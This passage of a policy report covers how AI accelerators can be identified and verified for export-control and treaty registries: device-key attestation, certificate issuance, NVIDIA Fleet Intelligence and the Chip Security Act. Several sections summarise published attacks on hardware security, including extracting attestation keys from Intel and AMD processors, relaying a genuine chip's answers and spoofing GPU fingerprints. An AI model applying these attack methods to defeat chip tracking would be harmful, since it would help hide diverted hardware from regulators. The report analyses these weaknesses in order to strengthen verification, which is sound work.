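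The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-center hardware designs, is drafting a way for someone other than the maker to certify these keys. Contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom worked on the draft. When a chip arrives, an operator would check its original certificate, then issue its own certificate for one of the chip's keys. If an attacker later broke into the maker's certificate system, the operator could still rely on the chips it had already certified.

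A treaty body could do the same when it registers a chip, and would have to trust the maker only on that day. The draft lets a chip hold certificates from several issuers at once, so two rival governments could each issue their own without relying on the other's.

SPDM has a command for requesting a new certificate, but the request is signed only with the new key, so it doesn't prove which device holds that key. An owner could generate keys on a laptop and register them as accelerator keys. The draft prevents this by having the device sign the request, together with a fresh nonce, using a key that already has a certificate.

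The issuer must also choose the right key to certify. If the key depends on the firmware, an update changes it, and the certificate stops working until someone restores the old firmware. If the key depends on field entropy, anyone who can program the fuses that hold it can change the device's identity. A treaty body dealing with an untrustworthy owner would do better to certify the first identity key, or to program the field entropy itself.

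This is mostly a plan for future accelerators. Several parts of the draft, including the section on issuing certificates, are still placeholders. BlueField-3 already accepts customer certificates, and so does ConnectX-9, according to NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates*. NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* rules out customer certificates for the company's external roots of trust. The chain the researchers found on the H100 contains only NVIDIA's certificates.

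### Google's TPUs and Chinese accelerators

Google designs its own AI accelerators, called TPUs, but has said more about the security of its servers than about identifiers in the TPU. In 2017 it described Titan, a security chip that it installs in servers and network cards. The factory generates unique key material for each Titan chip and stores it in a database with a record of the chip's origin. Google's certificate authority uses that database to decide which chips to trust. Google has run this registry of certified chips for years, but it covers Titan chips rather than TPUs, and only Google controls it.

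In 2025 Google also introduced Private AI Compute, a service that runs its models on TPUs and uses attestation to protect users' data. This shows that Google can attest a system that includes TPUs, but not that each TPU has its own certified key that an outsider could challenge. Most customers rent TPUs and never handle one, so an inspector would need Google's cooperation whether or not such keys exist.

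Among Chinese companies, Hygon has the system most similar to the American ones. It developed its first server processors under a license from AMD, and its confidential virtual machines use a similar chain of certificates that ends at a Hygon root. Hygon also makes AI accelerators, but its processor certificates don't identify the accelerators.

The die IDs of Huawei's Ascend accelerators are plain numbers, not keys. In 2024, Huawei researchers published Ascend-CC, a design that would add confidential computing and attestation to Ascend chips, but this doesn't show that the accelerators Huawei sells have certified keys. If they do, a foreign inspector would have to trust a Chinese root certificate, just as a Chinese inspector would have to trust NVIDIA's. Certificates from a second issuer would help in both cases.

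### What a valid answer proves

A valid answer proves that something able to use a certified device key responded after the verifier chose its nonce. If the key has never left its chip, the responder is a genuine accelerator that was running firmware matching the maker's reference values when it responded.

Attestation can also prove a minimum number of chips. If an owner provides valid attestations signed with 1,000 different device keys, the owner has access to at least 1,000 genuine accelerators, unless some of the keys are stolen. If the owner uses the same accelerator to attest for two buildings, the same public key will appear twice, which a registry can detect.

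The answer to a challenge doesn't show where the accelerator is, because an owner can relay the challenge. It also doesn't show who owns the accelerator, because NVIDIA issues the certificate during manufacturing and the GPU's answers don't change when someone resells it. The measurements don't record what the accelerator has computed.

If 990 of 1,000 registered accelerators respond, the other ten may be broken, switched off, in the wrong mode or in another country. An inspector would have to find and examine those ten to learn why they didn't respond.

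Valid answers can't show that an owner has declared every accelerator. An accelerator answers only when challenged, so an owner whose 1,000 declared accelerators all answer correctly could have another 1,000 in a building that the inspectors don't know about.

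## How device keys can fail, and what physical fingerprints add

A valid attestation answer can mislead a registry in three ways. The owner may have copied the device key out of its chip, a genuine chip somewhere else may be answering (a relay attack), or the maker's signing authority may have certified a key that belongs to no chip. Researchers have demonstrated the first on server processors and the second with a GPU.

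### Keys extracted from server processors

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe extracting a certified attestation key from an Intel server processor with fully updated firmware. They needed physical access to the server, control of its operating system and less than $1,000 worth of secondhand equipment to observe traffic between the processor and its memory. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. With the stolen key, the team could sign false reports on any computer. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they recovered keys belonging to a program in a protected virtual machine, a lesser result because AMD's own device key stayed secret.

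Intel replies in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope, which means it never promised to prevent them. Chuang and colleagues write that AMD takes the same position and that Intel told them no update can change the memory encryption in processors it has already sold.

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software, with no physical access, to extract the root secret from which an AMD EPYC Milan processor derives its signing keys. The attack requires full control of the server and the ability to replace its stored firmware, both of which any owner has. An attacker who has the secret can forge that processor's reports for any firmware version, including versions that AMD released to fix security flaws.

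AMD replied that it saw no need for action, because the attack begins with an older flaw. In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, AMD calls that flaw a legacy issue that it mitigated in 2021, and says the exploit is impossible on modern firmware. Modern firmware helps an owner who wants to keep intruders out, but an owner who wants to carry out the attack can reinstall the old firmware, because Milan's permanent startup code still accepts it.

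Shen and Qin also describe a 2021 attack in which Robert Buhren and colleagues obtained keys from three generations of AMD processors by disturbing their power supply at a precise moment. That attack usually requires opening the server, so AMD's security model excludes it too.

### No public case of an extracted GPU key

As of December 2026, there seems to be no public report of anyone extracting a device key from a GPU. The attack on Intel's processors probably wouldn't carry over directly, because it relied on memory modules outside the processor, and an H100's main memory is inside the sealed package. NVIDIA's patents also describe a fused key that only one small security processor can read.

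Attacks on other parts of a GPU are more common. heise's *GPUBreach* describes how researchers took over a system by flipping bits in the memory of an NVIDIA GPU. An attacker who controls the system could falsify a serial number that software reports, but that control doesn't by itself give them the fused key.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, cite a 2025 NVIDIA white paper as evidence that the company didn't design its confidential computing system to resist advanced attackers with physical access. They think such attackers could extract keys with focused ion beams or laser scanning microscopes, which other researchers have used against different chips. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* also excludes attacks that open the package, which it describes as difficult and likely to destroy the silicon.

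The lack of published cases is weak evidence that the keys are safe. Few academic groups can afford to ruin a series of GPUs that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a state that succeeded would have strong reason to keep it secret.

### Why extraction matters more to a registry

Intel and AMD can leave physical attacks out of their threat models because their customers mostly rent computers from large cloud companies. These customers worry about intruders and dishonest administrators, but can reasonably hope that nobody at the data center will attach probes to the server. A registry has to consider an owner who holds the chip for years, can hire a laboratory and may profit from cheating.

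The usual advice to customers is also circular for a registry. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users verify where a processor is, or accept only processors they know to be in secure buildings. A registry's purpose is to find out where chips are, so it can't rely on already knowing their locations to decide whether to trust their keys.

Even so, an extracted key is less useful against a registry. One stolen Intel key could be used to deceive any number of customers, because most of them only check that a processor is genuine. A registry lists a specific key for each accelerator, so an owner who wants to secretly sell 1,000 registered GPUs needs all 1,000 keys. If each extraction took one laboratory two weeks, extracting them all would take it 38 years.

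A method that destroys the accelerator while extracting its key is also almost useless for hiding a diversion, because the owner has nothing left to sell. The worst case for a registry would be a software flaw like the one in Milan, which an owner could exploit on thousands of chips at little cost per chip.

### A genuine chip that answers from elsewhere

A relay attack doesn't require a GPU key. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, then ran supposedly protected work without any protection. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that NVIDIA's GPUs don't tie their reports to the virtual machine they serve, so an attacker can "borrow" a valid report from another GPU.

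That demonstration also used the stolen Intel key because the customer's software checked the processor as well. A registry that challenged only the GPU would be easier to deceive. The owner would need a computer at the declared address, a network connection and the real GPU running normally in another country.

*PRA-TLS* (2026) proposes a defense for protected applications in which part of the exchange depends on a secret key. Two programs can both derive that key only if they run on the same machine under the same conditions. This would catch an owner who borrowed only the evidence from a second machine. It probably wouldn't catch one who forwarded the whole exchange to another complete server, because both programs would then be on that server.

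Timing the reply can expose a long-distance relay. Alpay and Alpay tested this method on a rented B200, a data-center GPU from the Blackwell generation. They used 168 measuring points on the public internet to place the GPU within 44 kilometers of its declared data center and rule out 11 decoy locations. Only a quick reply is informative, because an owner can always add delay.

However, the verifier has to know how long the chip takes to compute its answer. For each millisecond of uncertainty, the chip could be up to 150 kilometers farther away. Timing also fails if the owner has extracted the key and put it on a computer at the declared address.

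### A compromised or coerced signing authority

Someone who extracts a device key can imitate one accelerator, but someone with the maker's signing key could certify any number of accelerators that don't exist, without touching a chip. There seems to be no public report of anyone stealing a key that NVIDIA, AMD or Intel uses to certify devices.

Attackers have stolen other signing keys from chip companies. In 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ leaked two certificates that NVIDIA had used to sign drivers, along with their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but criminals still used them to make malware look like NVIDIA software. Companies normally guard the keys at the top of a certificate chain more closely than the keys they use to sign routine software releases, so the leak shows only that attackers could break into NVIDIA's network.

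An attacker may also get around the signing authority without stealing its key. In one case, AMD's processors didn't properly check the signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor, so someone with administrator rights could load an unapproved version. AMD released an update and changed the attestation report to show whether a machine has it.

The other case is closer to the problem a registry would face. According to Club386's *AMD just confirmed its CPUs have a TPM vulnerability*, Intel's researchers found that an attacker with privileged access could obtain a credential for a false key in a computer's TPM. AMD has been sending fixes to motherboard makers since May 2026. A registry that issued its own certificates would have to prevent the same mistake, or it would certify keys that aren't in the hardware.

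A registry can limit the damage from a stolen signing key if the maker gives it a list of device keys as the chips are produced. The registry would then reject any key that wasn't on the list, even one with a valid certificate. This doesn't help if the maker cheats or a government forces it to. The maker could register 1,000 invented accelerators at a declared site and send 1,000 real ones to a secret site. The number registered would still match the factory's output, and small computers holding the invented accelerators' keys could answer every challenge.

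### Keys that owners can't replace

A device key in fuses lasts as long as the chip, but the cryptography that protects it could be broken sooner. The H100 and AMD's Milan processors both sign with elliptic-curve cryptography. On a curve with about 2ᵇ points, the best published general attack takes about 2^(b/2) steps to calculate a private key from the public one. For a 256-bit curve, that is 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take a computer doing a billion billion steps per second about ten trillion years. If a new method cut the work to 2⁸⁰ steps, the same computer would need two weeks.

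Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on December 5, 2026 that each had found mathematical weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" (Anthropic, 2026). The companies wrote that these weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards rest on different mathematics, chosen to resist quantum computers.

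The statement doesn't name an algorithm, but AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) summarizes a New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that the flaw is in elliptic-curve cryptography. By that account, Anthropic found the flaw in October and OpenAI largely reproduced the finding in November. If the report is right, the findings concern the family of schemes that NVIDIA's and AMD's device keys use.

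It's still unclear how much the reported flaws weaken encryption. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat", but said in a joint statement with two other agencies the same day that there was no immediate and widespread threat. A weakness could apply only to certain elliptic curves, or save an attacker too little work to matter.

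A practical attack would be worse for a registry than the extraction of a single device's key. The maker's public keys are in every device's certificate chain, so an attacker who calculated one of the matching private keys could certify as many false accelerators as needed without opening a GPU.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027. NVIDIA could also switch its servers and verification software, but it can't change the fuses in GPUs it has sold. It might be able to add a post-quantum key through a firmware update, if the chip contains another secret never used with the old scheme. The old key could be used to certify the new one only while people still trust the old scheme. After that, an inspector would have to visit each accelerator to certify its new key.

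A newer signature scheme isn't necessarily safer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports a finding, published in July, that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. No production system was using HAWK, but a chipmaker that had built it into silicon could not have removed it.

### Physically unclonable functions

No two chips are exactly alike, even from the same wafer. Their transistors and wires differ slightly in size and composition, which makes some circuits a little faster than others. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that turns these differences into an identity. The maker doesn't choose this identity and can't deliberately make a second chip with the same one.

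One common type of physical fingerprint uses ordinary memory cells. Each cell has two halves that should match, and when the power comes on, the slightly stronger half determines whether the cell starts as 0 or 1. Most cells start the same way every time. Two readings of one chip might differ in 5 to 10 percent of the bits, while readings of two different chips differ in about half.

With 1,000 independent cells, two chips would differ in 500 bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. If a verifier accepted up to 200 differing bits, a genuine chip would pass easily, and a different chip would pass by accident only if its count of differing bits were 19 standard deviations below the average.

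A chip can correct the unstable bits and use the result as the secret behind a device key. The secret disappears when the power is off, so an attacker who examined the fuses under a microscope would not find it. But the chip has to recreate the secret to use it, and a software flaw could expose it then. A PUF doesn't prevent relay either.

Other PUFs respond directly to many challenges. Researchers have used machine learning to predict the responses of some designs after collecting enough examples, so "unclonable" describes the physical circuit and not necessarily its behavior.

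A dedicated PUF has to be designed into the chip, so it can't be added to GPUs already in use. The public research on the H100 describes a fused key but no PUF.

### Fingerprints from a GPU's ordinary behavior

The alternative is to measure variation in the circuits that a GPU already has. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) showed that a website could tell apart GPUs of the same model by timing small drawing tasks, which reveal differences in speed between a GPU's execution units. The researchers were warning about a new way to track people online, but a registry could use the same effect to recognize a missing accelerator.

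Conditions in that experiment were mild. According to Bitdefender, the GPUs ran between 26.4°C and 37°C, with no changes in voltage. An accelerator under load gets much hotter. Alpay and Alpay ran an RTX 5090 gaming card at full load for six hours, and its median temperature was 62°C.

Alpay and Alpay measured how long each part of that card took to reach different regions of memory. The resulting map barely changed over the six hours, with a median variation of 0.09 clock cycles. It also distinguished the card from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100 percent accuracy. These are different products with different amounts of memory, so, as Alpay and Alpay acknowledge, the test doesn't show that the method can distinguish two cards of the same model.

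They argue that such a map prevents relay attacks, since another GPU wouldn't reproduce it. That holds only if the responder has to make a new measurement. An owner who had recorded the map could have any computer send it again, perhaps with a little random noise added. A fingerprint for a registry therefore needs a fresh challenge, just as a device key does.

### Tee and Happel's experiment

Tee and Happel built a program that fingerprints a GPU by making its processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, race to increase a shared counter. Each unit records the number it sees when its turn comes, and the order of turns varies from GPU to GPU. The verifier sends a seed, a number that determines which threads take part and how long each one waits, so a new seed produces a different fingerprint.

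They rented 24 NVIDIA H200 GPUs, all the same model, through the cloud marketplace vast.ai. They ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, which gave 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds. To compare fingerprints *F* and *G*, they added up the differences between corresponding values:

*D*(*F*, *G*) = Σ |*F*ᵢ − *G*ᵢ|

For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the registered record and two as later checks. The program attributed each check to the GPU with the closest registered fingerprint for that seed. In a second version of the test, it used the better match from a pair of checks.

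| Method | Correct identifications | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run per check | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Best of two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

A smaller test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds confirmed that different seeds produce clearly different fingerprints.

These are good results for software that needs no change to the hardware and no secret from NVIDIA. But the sample is tiny compared with the number of accelerators a registry would cover. The confidence interval for paired runs allows an error rate of 1.5 percent, which would mean 1,500 mistakes per 100,000 accelerators checked. More runs per check would probably reduce the errors.

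The task was also easier than the one a registry faces. The program always chose the closest of 24 known GPUs, so it would have assigned even an unregistered GPU to one of them. A registry has to reject a fingerprint that isn't close enough to the claimed accelerator's record. An owner with thousands of spare GPUs could search among them for one whose fingerprint resembled the missing accelerator's.

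Nobody knows yet how long these fingerprints last. Tee and Happel didn't test whether they survive aging, transport, restarts or changes in temperature. Years of heavy use slowly alter a chip's transistors, and if the fingerprint drifted too, an honest owner would eventually appear to be cheating. Tee and Happel suggest modeling the drift or recording each GPU under a range of conditions. The registry could also update its record after each successful check, but someone trying to cheat might then gradually shift the record toward another GPU.

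Imitation is the harder problem. The method is secure only if the owner can't simulate the GPU or run the program faster than expected. Tee and Happel haven't shown either, and they expect that doing so will take several rounds of other people trying to break the method. An owner who cut the 2.9-second runtime by just 1 percent, for example by raising the clock speed, would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel to a GPU more than 4,000 kilometers away and back. The paper gives no figure for how much the runtime varies between runs.

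The registry would also have to record many secret answers in advance. It can use each seed only once, because the owner could store the answer and reuse it. Daily checks for five years would require 1,826 seeds per GPU. With eight runs per seed, registration would take almost 12 hours per GPU. Anyone who stole the recorded answers could impersonate every GPU in the database, whereas a list of public keys is safe to publish.

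A fingerprint would be most useful as an addition to the device key, because an owner would then have to both extract the key and imitate the GPU's behavior to spoof it. For now, the key is better tested. NVIDIA's customers already rely on it, while the fingerprint has worked on 24 rented GPUs whose users weren't trying to deceive anyone.

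## Who can read and check each identifier

Reading an identifier requires access to the machine, which the owner usually controls. To check a plain number, such as a serial number or an ECID, the checker must compare it with the maker's list of issued numbers, which takes either the maker's help or a copy of its records. Anyone can check a device key using a certificate that the maker signs once at the factory.

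### What each party can see

A visitor who walks through a data center with the owner's permission can read the labels on racks and on the outside of servers. The module labels are inside the servers, which the owner would have to shut down and open. Several server makers have web pages where anyone can enter a serial number and see its warranty status. This confirms that the number exists, but not that it belongs to the machine with that label.

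The server's administrator can read the most identifiers and needs no outsider's consent, but in a registry the administrator works for the party under inspection. The driver reports board serial numbers, UUIDs and PDIs, the BMC usually supplies a second list, and some Intel and Huawei accelerators also report die IDs. The administrator can ask supported GPUs for signed answers too. According to NVIDIA's *Installation*, its local verification program needs full administrator rights only if it has to mark the GPU as ready for use. An employee with an ordinary account might therefore be able to run a check.

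A cloud tenant sees only the identifiers that the provider's software passes through. Someone who rents a whole server without virtualization can read nearly everything an administrator can, although the provider normally keeps the BMC to itself. If the provider has enabled confidential computing, the tenant can also request a signed response and verify it independently. A regulator could therefore rent GPUs as an ordinary customer and record their public device keys without announcing an inspection. But the provider would choose which GPUs to assign, so the regulator would learn nothing about any GPUs the provider kept off the market.

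The server maker handles every module during assembly and can record its label and the numbers stored in it. After the sale, it sees only what customers send, such as diagnostic logs with a repair request. It can check a chassis number against its own records, but it needs the chip designer's certificates to verify that a GPU is genuine.

The chip designer can read every identifier before the sale, presumably including the ECID. After the sale, it also needs the owner's cooperation. NVIDIA says its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, so it cannot find one that the owner keeps offline. It does inspect customer sites and ask owners to install reporting software.

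The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export authority, can read export filings. American agents with a warrant can seize and examine hardware, as they did in the Houston case. Abroad, BIS officers need the buyer's permission to enter and usually the host government's agreement to visit. During a visit, an officer could request signed responses from running machines and check them on a laptop.

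A foreign inspector, such as one sent by a rival government under a treaty, can read only what the agreement and the host allow. The inspector can test a signature without contacting NVIDIA but has to trust that NVIDIA certified only real GPUs. To check a serial number or an ECID, the inspector would need factory records that the maker might refuse to share.

| Party | What it can read | Whose consent it needs | Can it check the answer without the maker? |
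|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | Outside labels | Site owner | No |
| Administrator | Serial numbers, UUIDs, PDIs, BMC records, some die IDs, signed answers | No outsider's | Signed answers, in part |
| Cloud tenant | Whatever the provider exposes, sometimes including signed answers | Provider | Signed answers, in part |
| Server maker | Labels and stored numbers during assembly; customers' logs later | Nobody during assembly; the customer later | Its own server numbers; signed GPU answers in part |
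| Chip designer | Every identifier before sale; what owners report later | Nobody before sale; the owner later | It is the maker |
| Export authority | Filings and labels; electronic identifiers if the machine is running | Buyer and usually the host government abroad; nobody with a US warrant | Signed answers, in part |
| Foreign inspector | Whatever the treaty allows | Host government and owner | Signed answers, in part, if it trusts the maker's certificates |

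A checker can verify the signature without NVIDIA's help, but needs information from NVIDIA to judge the GPU's firmware and to find out whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

NVIDIA's main tool for seeing GPUs after it has sold them is Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service. The company announced it in December 2025 as an optional dashboard for finding GPUs that were overheating, faulty or idle. NVIDIA later released it to all owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-center GPUs, after trials with customers including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. It works as follows:

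1. The owner creates an enrollment token, which is a temporary password, on NVIDIA's website.
2. The owner installs a small program called an agent on each server and enrolls it with the token. The agent receives credentials for sending data to NVIDIA.
3. The agent collects readings from the GPUs and the rest of the server. By default, it updates the inventory every hour.
4. Once a day by default, or on demand, the agent asks each supported GPU for signed measurements and sends them to NVIDIA's verification service.
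5. The verification service returns a pass or a fail, which appears on the owner's dashboard.

NVIDIA's *fleet-intelligence-agent* (2026) lists readings of each GPU's power, temperature, clock speed, memory, workload and errors, and of the server's processor, disk and network use. The agent can also report the server's system UUID and network interfaces, according to NVIDIA's *Usage*. The dashboard adds the driver and operating system versions. NVIDIA describes the agent as read-only and publishes its source code, so a customer can confirm that it doesn't change settings or copy the work running on the GPUs.

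Most of this information is only as reliable as the owner's software. NVIDIA's *Architecture* shows GPU data passing through the driver and the NVML library before it reaches the Fleet Intelligence agent, so false data from an altered driver would reach the agent just as it reaches nvidia-smi. An owner could also alter the agent, since its code is public.

An owner can download the inventory as a CSV file, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. Anyone can edit a CSV file, so an auditor should get the data from NVIDIA or watch the owner download it. The service keeps data for only 365 days by default, while US export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years. An auditor could find out where a GPU was two years ago only if the owner had chosen a longer period or saved old reports.

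### The daily integrity check

The signed measurements are much harder to falsify than the rest of the data. At enrollment, the agent stores an address for obtaining nonces, which suggests that NVIDIA's service chooses these random challenges, as a sound check requires.

Fleet Intelligence supports this check on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not on Hopper. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* states that the check applies to systems with confidential computing switched off. Owners who run their clusters that way can therefore enroll them without the reset required by the procedure tested on the H100.

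Hopper GPUs do have device keys. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the confidential-computing procedure has the same steps for a single Hopper GPU as for a single Blackwell GPU. The most likely explanation for the gap is that Hopper can't produce signed reports with confidential-computing mode off, although NVIDIA could have other reasons. Because of this gap, Fleet Intelligence offers only what the owner's software reports for an H100 or H200. Both models were among the GPUs in the Super Micro case.

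The owner can also set how often the check runs, up to once every five minutes, or turn it off, according to NVIDIA's configuration guide. NVIDIA would presumably notice if results stopped arriving, but it would have to ask the owner why.

Passing the integrity check does not show where a GPU is. The dashboard groups servers by "compute zone", meaning machines in the same physical or cloud location. In recent versions, the owner supplies the zone's name at enrollment, and the agent sends it to NVIDIA. An owner could enter "Frankfurt" for a server in Shenzhen, and a genuine GPU there could still pass.

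The service may have a better source of location data. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service estimates where GPUs are by combining the agent's readings with communication delays. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays a report that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of such timing at about 20 miles at best. An error of 20 miles corresponds to about 0.2 milliseconds of round-trip time at the speed of light. That accuracy would be enough to distinguish Germany from China, but it might not separate Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait.

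### The requirement for cloud providers outside the United States

On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it will require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning companies outside the US whose main business is renting out GPUs. NVIDIA describes the service as a way for these customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and says it already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. NVIDIA will also keep sending people to customer sites to check that products are where they should be.

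The announcement came three days before NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee about export controls. Bloomberg described the new policy as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). A year earlier, NVIDIA had presented the same tool as opt-in software for keeping GPUs healthy.

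One hundred thousand GPUs would fill about 1,400 of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks. That is a large deployment for a new service, but NVIDIA has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its DGX Cloud alone. The company hasn't said how many of the covered GPUs are Blackwell or newer, so the number that can give signed answers is unknown. Voltgrid News points out that the announcement also lacks a start date, a list of covered models and a penalty for providers that refuse. The announcement doesn't specify whether BIS will receive data outside audits.

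The biggest weakness is that owners install the agent themselves. A smuggler who diverts a server before anyone enrolls it doesn't need to forge anything, because the server never reports to NVIDIA's service. An owner can also remove an enrolled server with one command, which NVIDIA provides for purposes such as retiring old equipment.

Suppose a provider buys 10,000 Blackwell GPUs, enrolls 9,000 and sells the other 1,000 to a smuggler. All 9,000 pass their daily checks, so the dashboard shows no problem. The fraud is discovered only if someone compares the enrollments with sales records and asks about the missing GPUs. The provider can then say that they are in storage, as the conspirators in the Super Micro case allegedly did, and an inspector has to check in person.

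This comparison would still be better than an audit of labels. The provider would have to account for 1,000 particular GPUs, and stickers would not satisfy an inspector who asked to see those GPUs running. But it works only if NVIDIA or BIS treats a failure to enroll as a reason to investigate. Without that follow-up, requiring customers to install software would mostly document honest customers.

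The requirement also depends on who counts as a neocloud. The Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case allegedly ordered servers as if for its own use, so a similar buyer might claim to be exempt because it doesn't rent out GPUs. NVIDIA could close this gap by applying the rule to every large buyer abroad.

Honest buyers may willingly enroll in Fleet Intelligence if it helps them get export licenses. In November 2026, BIS began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, an executive at a reseller with customers in Malaysia, said the reseller would promise to use the tool if that helped its customers get approval. BIS could also make continued enrollment a license condition, so that a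 buyer whose chips disappeared without explanation would put its future purchases at risk.

### Checks on NVIDIA's servers and checks run locally

Fleet Intelligence sends its evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which checks it. Other companies also rely on NRAS. An Intel service can check a server's processor and up to eight GPUs in one request, but it normally forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS and includes NVIDIA's verdict in its reply (Intel, 2026). If NRAS is unavailable, Intel's service returns an error.

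A checker can instead run the verification program locally, without waiting for NRAS to evaluate each request. Intel also supports this. The local program still gets its firmware reference values and certificate revocation information from NVIDIA.

| Part of the check | On NVIDIA's servers | On the checker's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Test the signature and certificate chain | NVIDIA does it | The checker does it, with a saved root certificate |
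| Compare the firmware with approved versions | NVIDIA does it | The checker does it, with reference values from NVIDIA |
| Look for revoked certificates | NVIDIA does it | The checker has to ask NVIDIA |
| Trust that each certificate belongs to a real GPU | Depends on NVIDIA | Depends on NVIDIA |

An inspector could work offline by downloading the root certificate and reference values in advance, though the reference values would need occasional updates. In a sample result that Intel publishes, the certificates for NVIDIA's reference values expire in late 2027, while the GPU's own certificate chain lasts until the end of the year 9999. A GPU certificate that practically never expires suits a permanent registry, but NVIDIA can withdraw it only by revoking it, and an offline inspector would continue to accept it after that.

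An inspector who wants to know only which GPU answered could skip the other two steps, because the signature and certificate chain are enough to identify the device key. However, the GPU might be running old firmware with a flaw that lets its owner misuse the key. The comparison with reference values is partly meant to detect such firmware.

Local checking protects an inspector against some forms of interference. NVIDIA couldn't cut off the inspector's access to a saved copy of the program, and someone who broke into NRAS couldn't make a failed signature check look like a pass. NVIDIA also learns less about the inspection, although it can still see that somebody is interested in a certificate when they request its revocation status. Neither local checking nor NRAS helps if NVIDIA has certified keys for GPUs that don't exist.

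For BIS, the risk of relying on NVIDIA is more practical than political, because American courts can punish the company for lying. A Chinese inspector would lack that assurance and have good reason to insist on local checks.

### The Chip Security Act

NVIDIA could drop or relax its requirement because it is a company policy. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would let the US government require something similar by law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach this bill and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. The other two would restrict sales of advanced chips and of chipmaking equipment to China.

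Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave his approval on December 3, 2026. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a more cautious account from Politico, which called Scott's support a significant endorsement of measures that lawmakers want included. As of December 4, the bill was not yet law, and its final wording was uncertain because leaders had not released the text of the defense package. Its prospects are good because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

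The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The definition, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Periodic audits at the buyer's site and checks of a chip's location by timing signals would both count. Commerce would choose among the measures.

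The bill could therefore lead to very different systems. If Commerce chose answers signed with device keys, a smuggler would have to relay each challenge or extract a key. If it chose audits and its auditors kept comparing stickers with paperwork, a smuggler could try the trick prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, said at the December hearing that exported chips should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", but the committee's version doesn't require a tag or any particular identifier.

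Rehman, who stresses having no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits needn't be random or unannounced, which gives owners time to move incriminating equipment. The hair dryer footage supports this objection, because the alleged relabeling happened the day before the inspection. Commerce could fix this in its regulations even if Congress doesn't change the wording.

### The dispute over feasibility

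The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had reacted to the idea of tracking chips in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes the interview. Foster said the representatives never put this in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine's request to confirm it.

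Foster supports the bill and was recalling a private conversation, so that account alone would be weak evidence. NVIDIA's announcement less than three weeks later makes it more believable, because a company that will require customers to report the identity and location of their GPUs can hardly consider all such reporting infeasible.

The association could still be right about stricter tracking. Fleet Intelligence shows that NVIDIA can collect reports from owners who cooperate, but nobody has shown that the company can reliably locate a GPU whose owner has a laboratory, a relay and a strong reason to cheat. The committee's version allows for this difference because it calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law. Commerce could therefore require enrollment and signed answers soon, and wait for evidence before relying on precise location checks.

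### Beijing's objections

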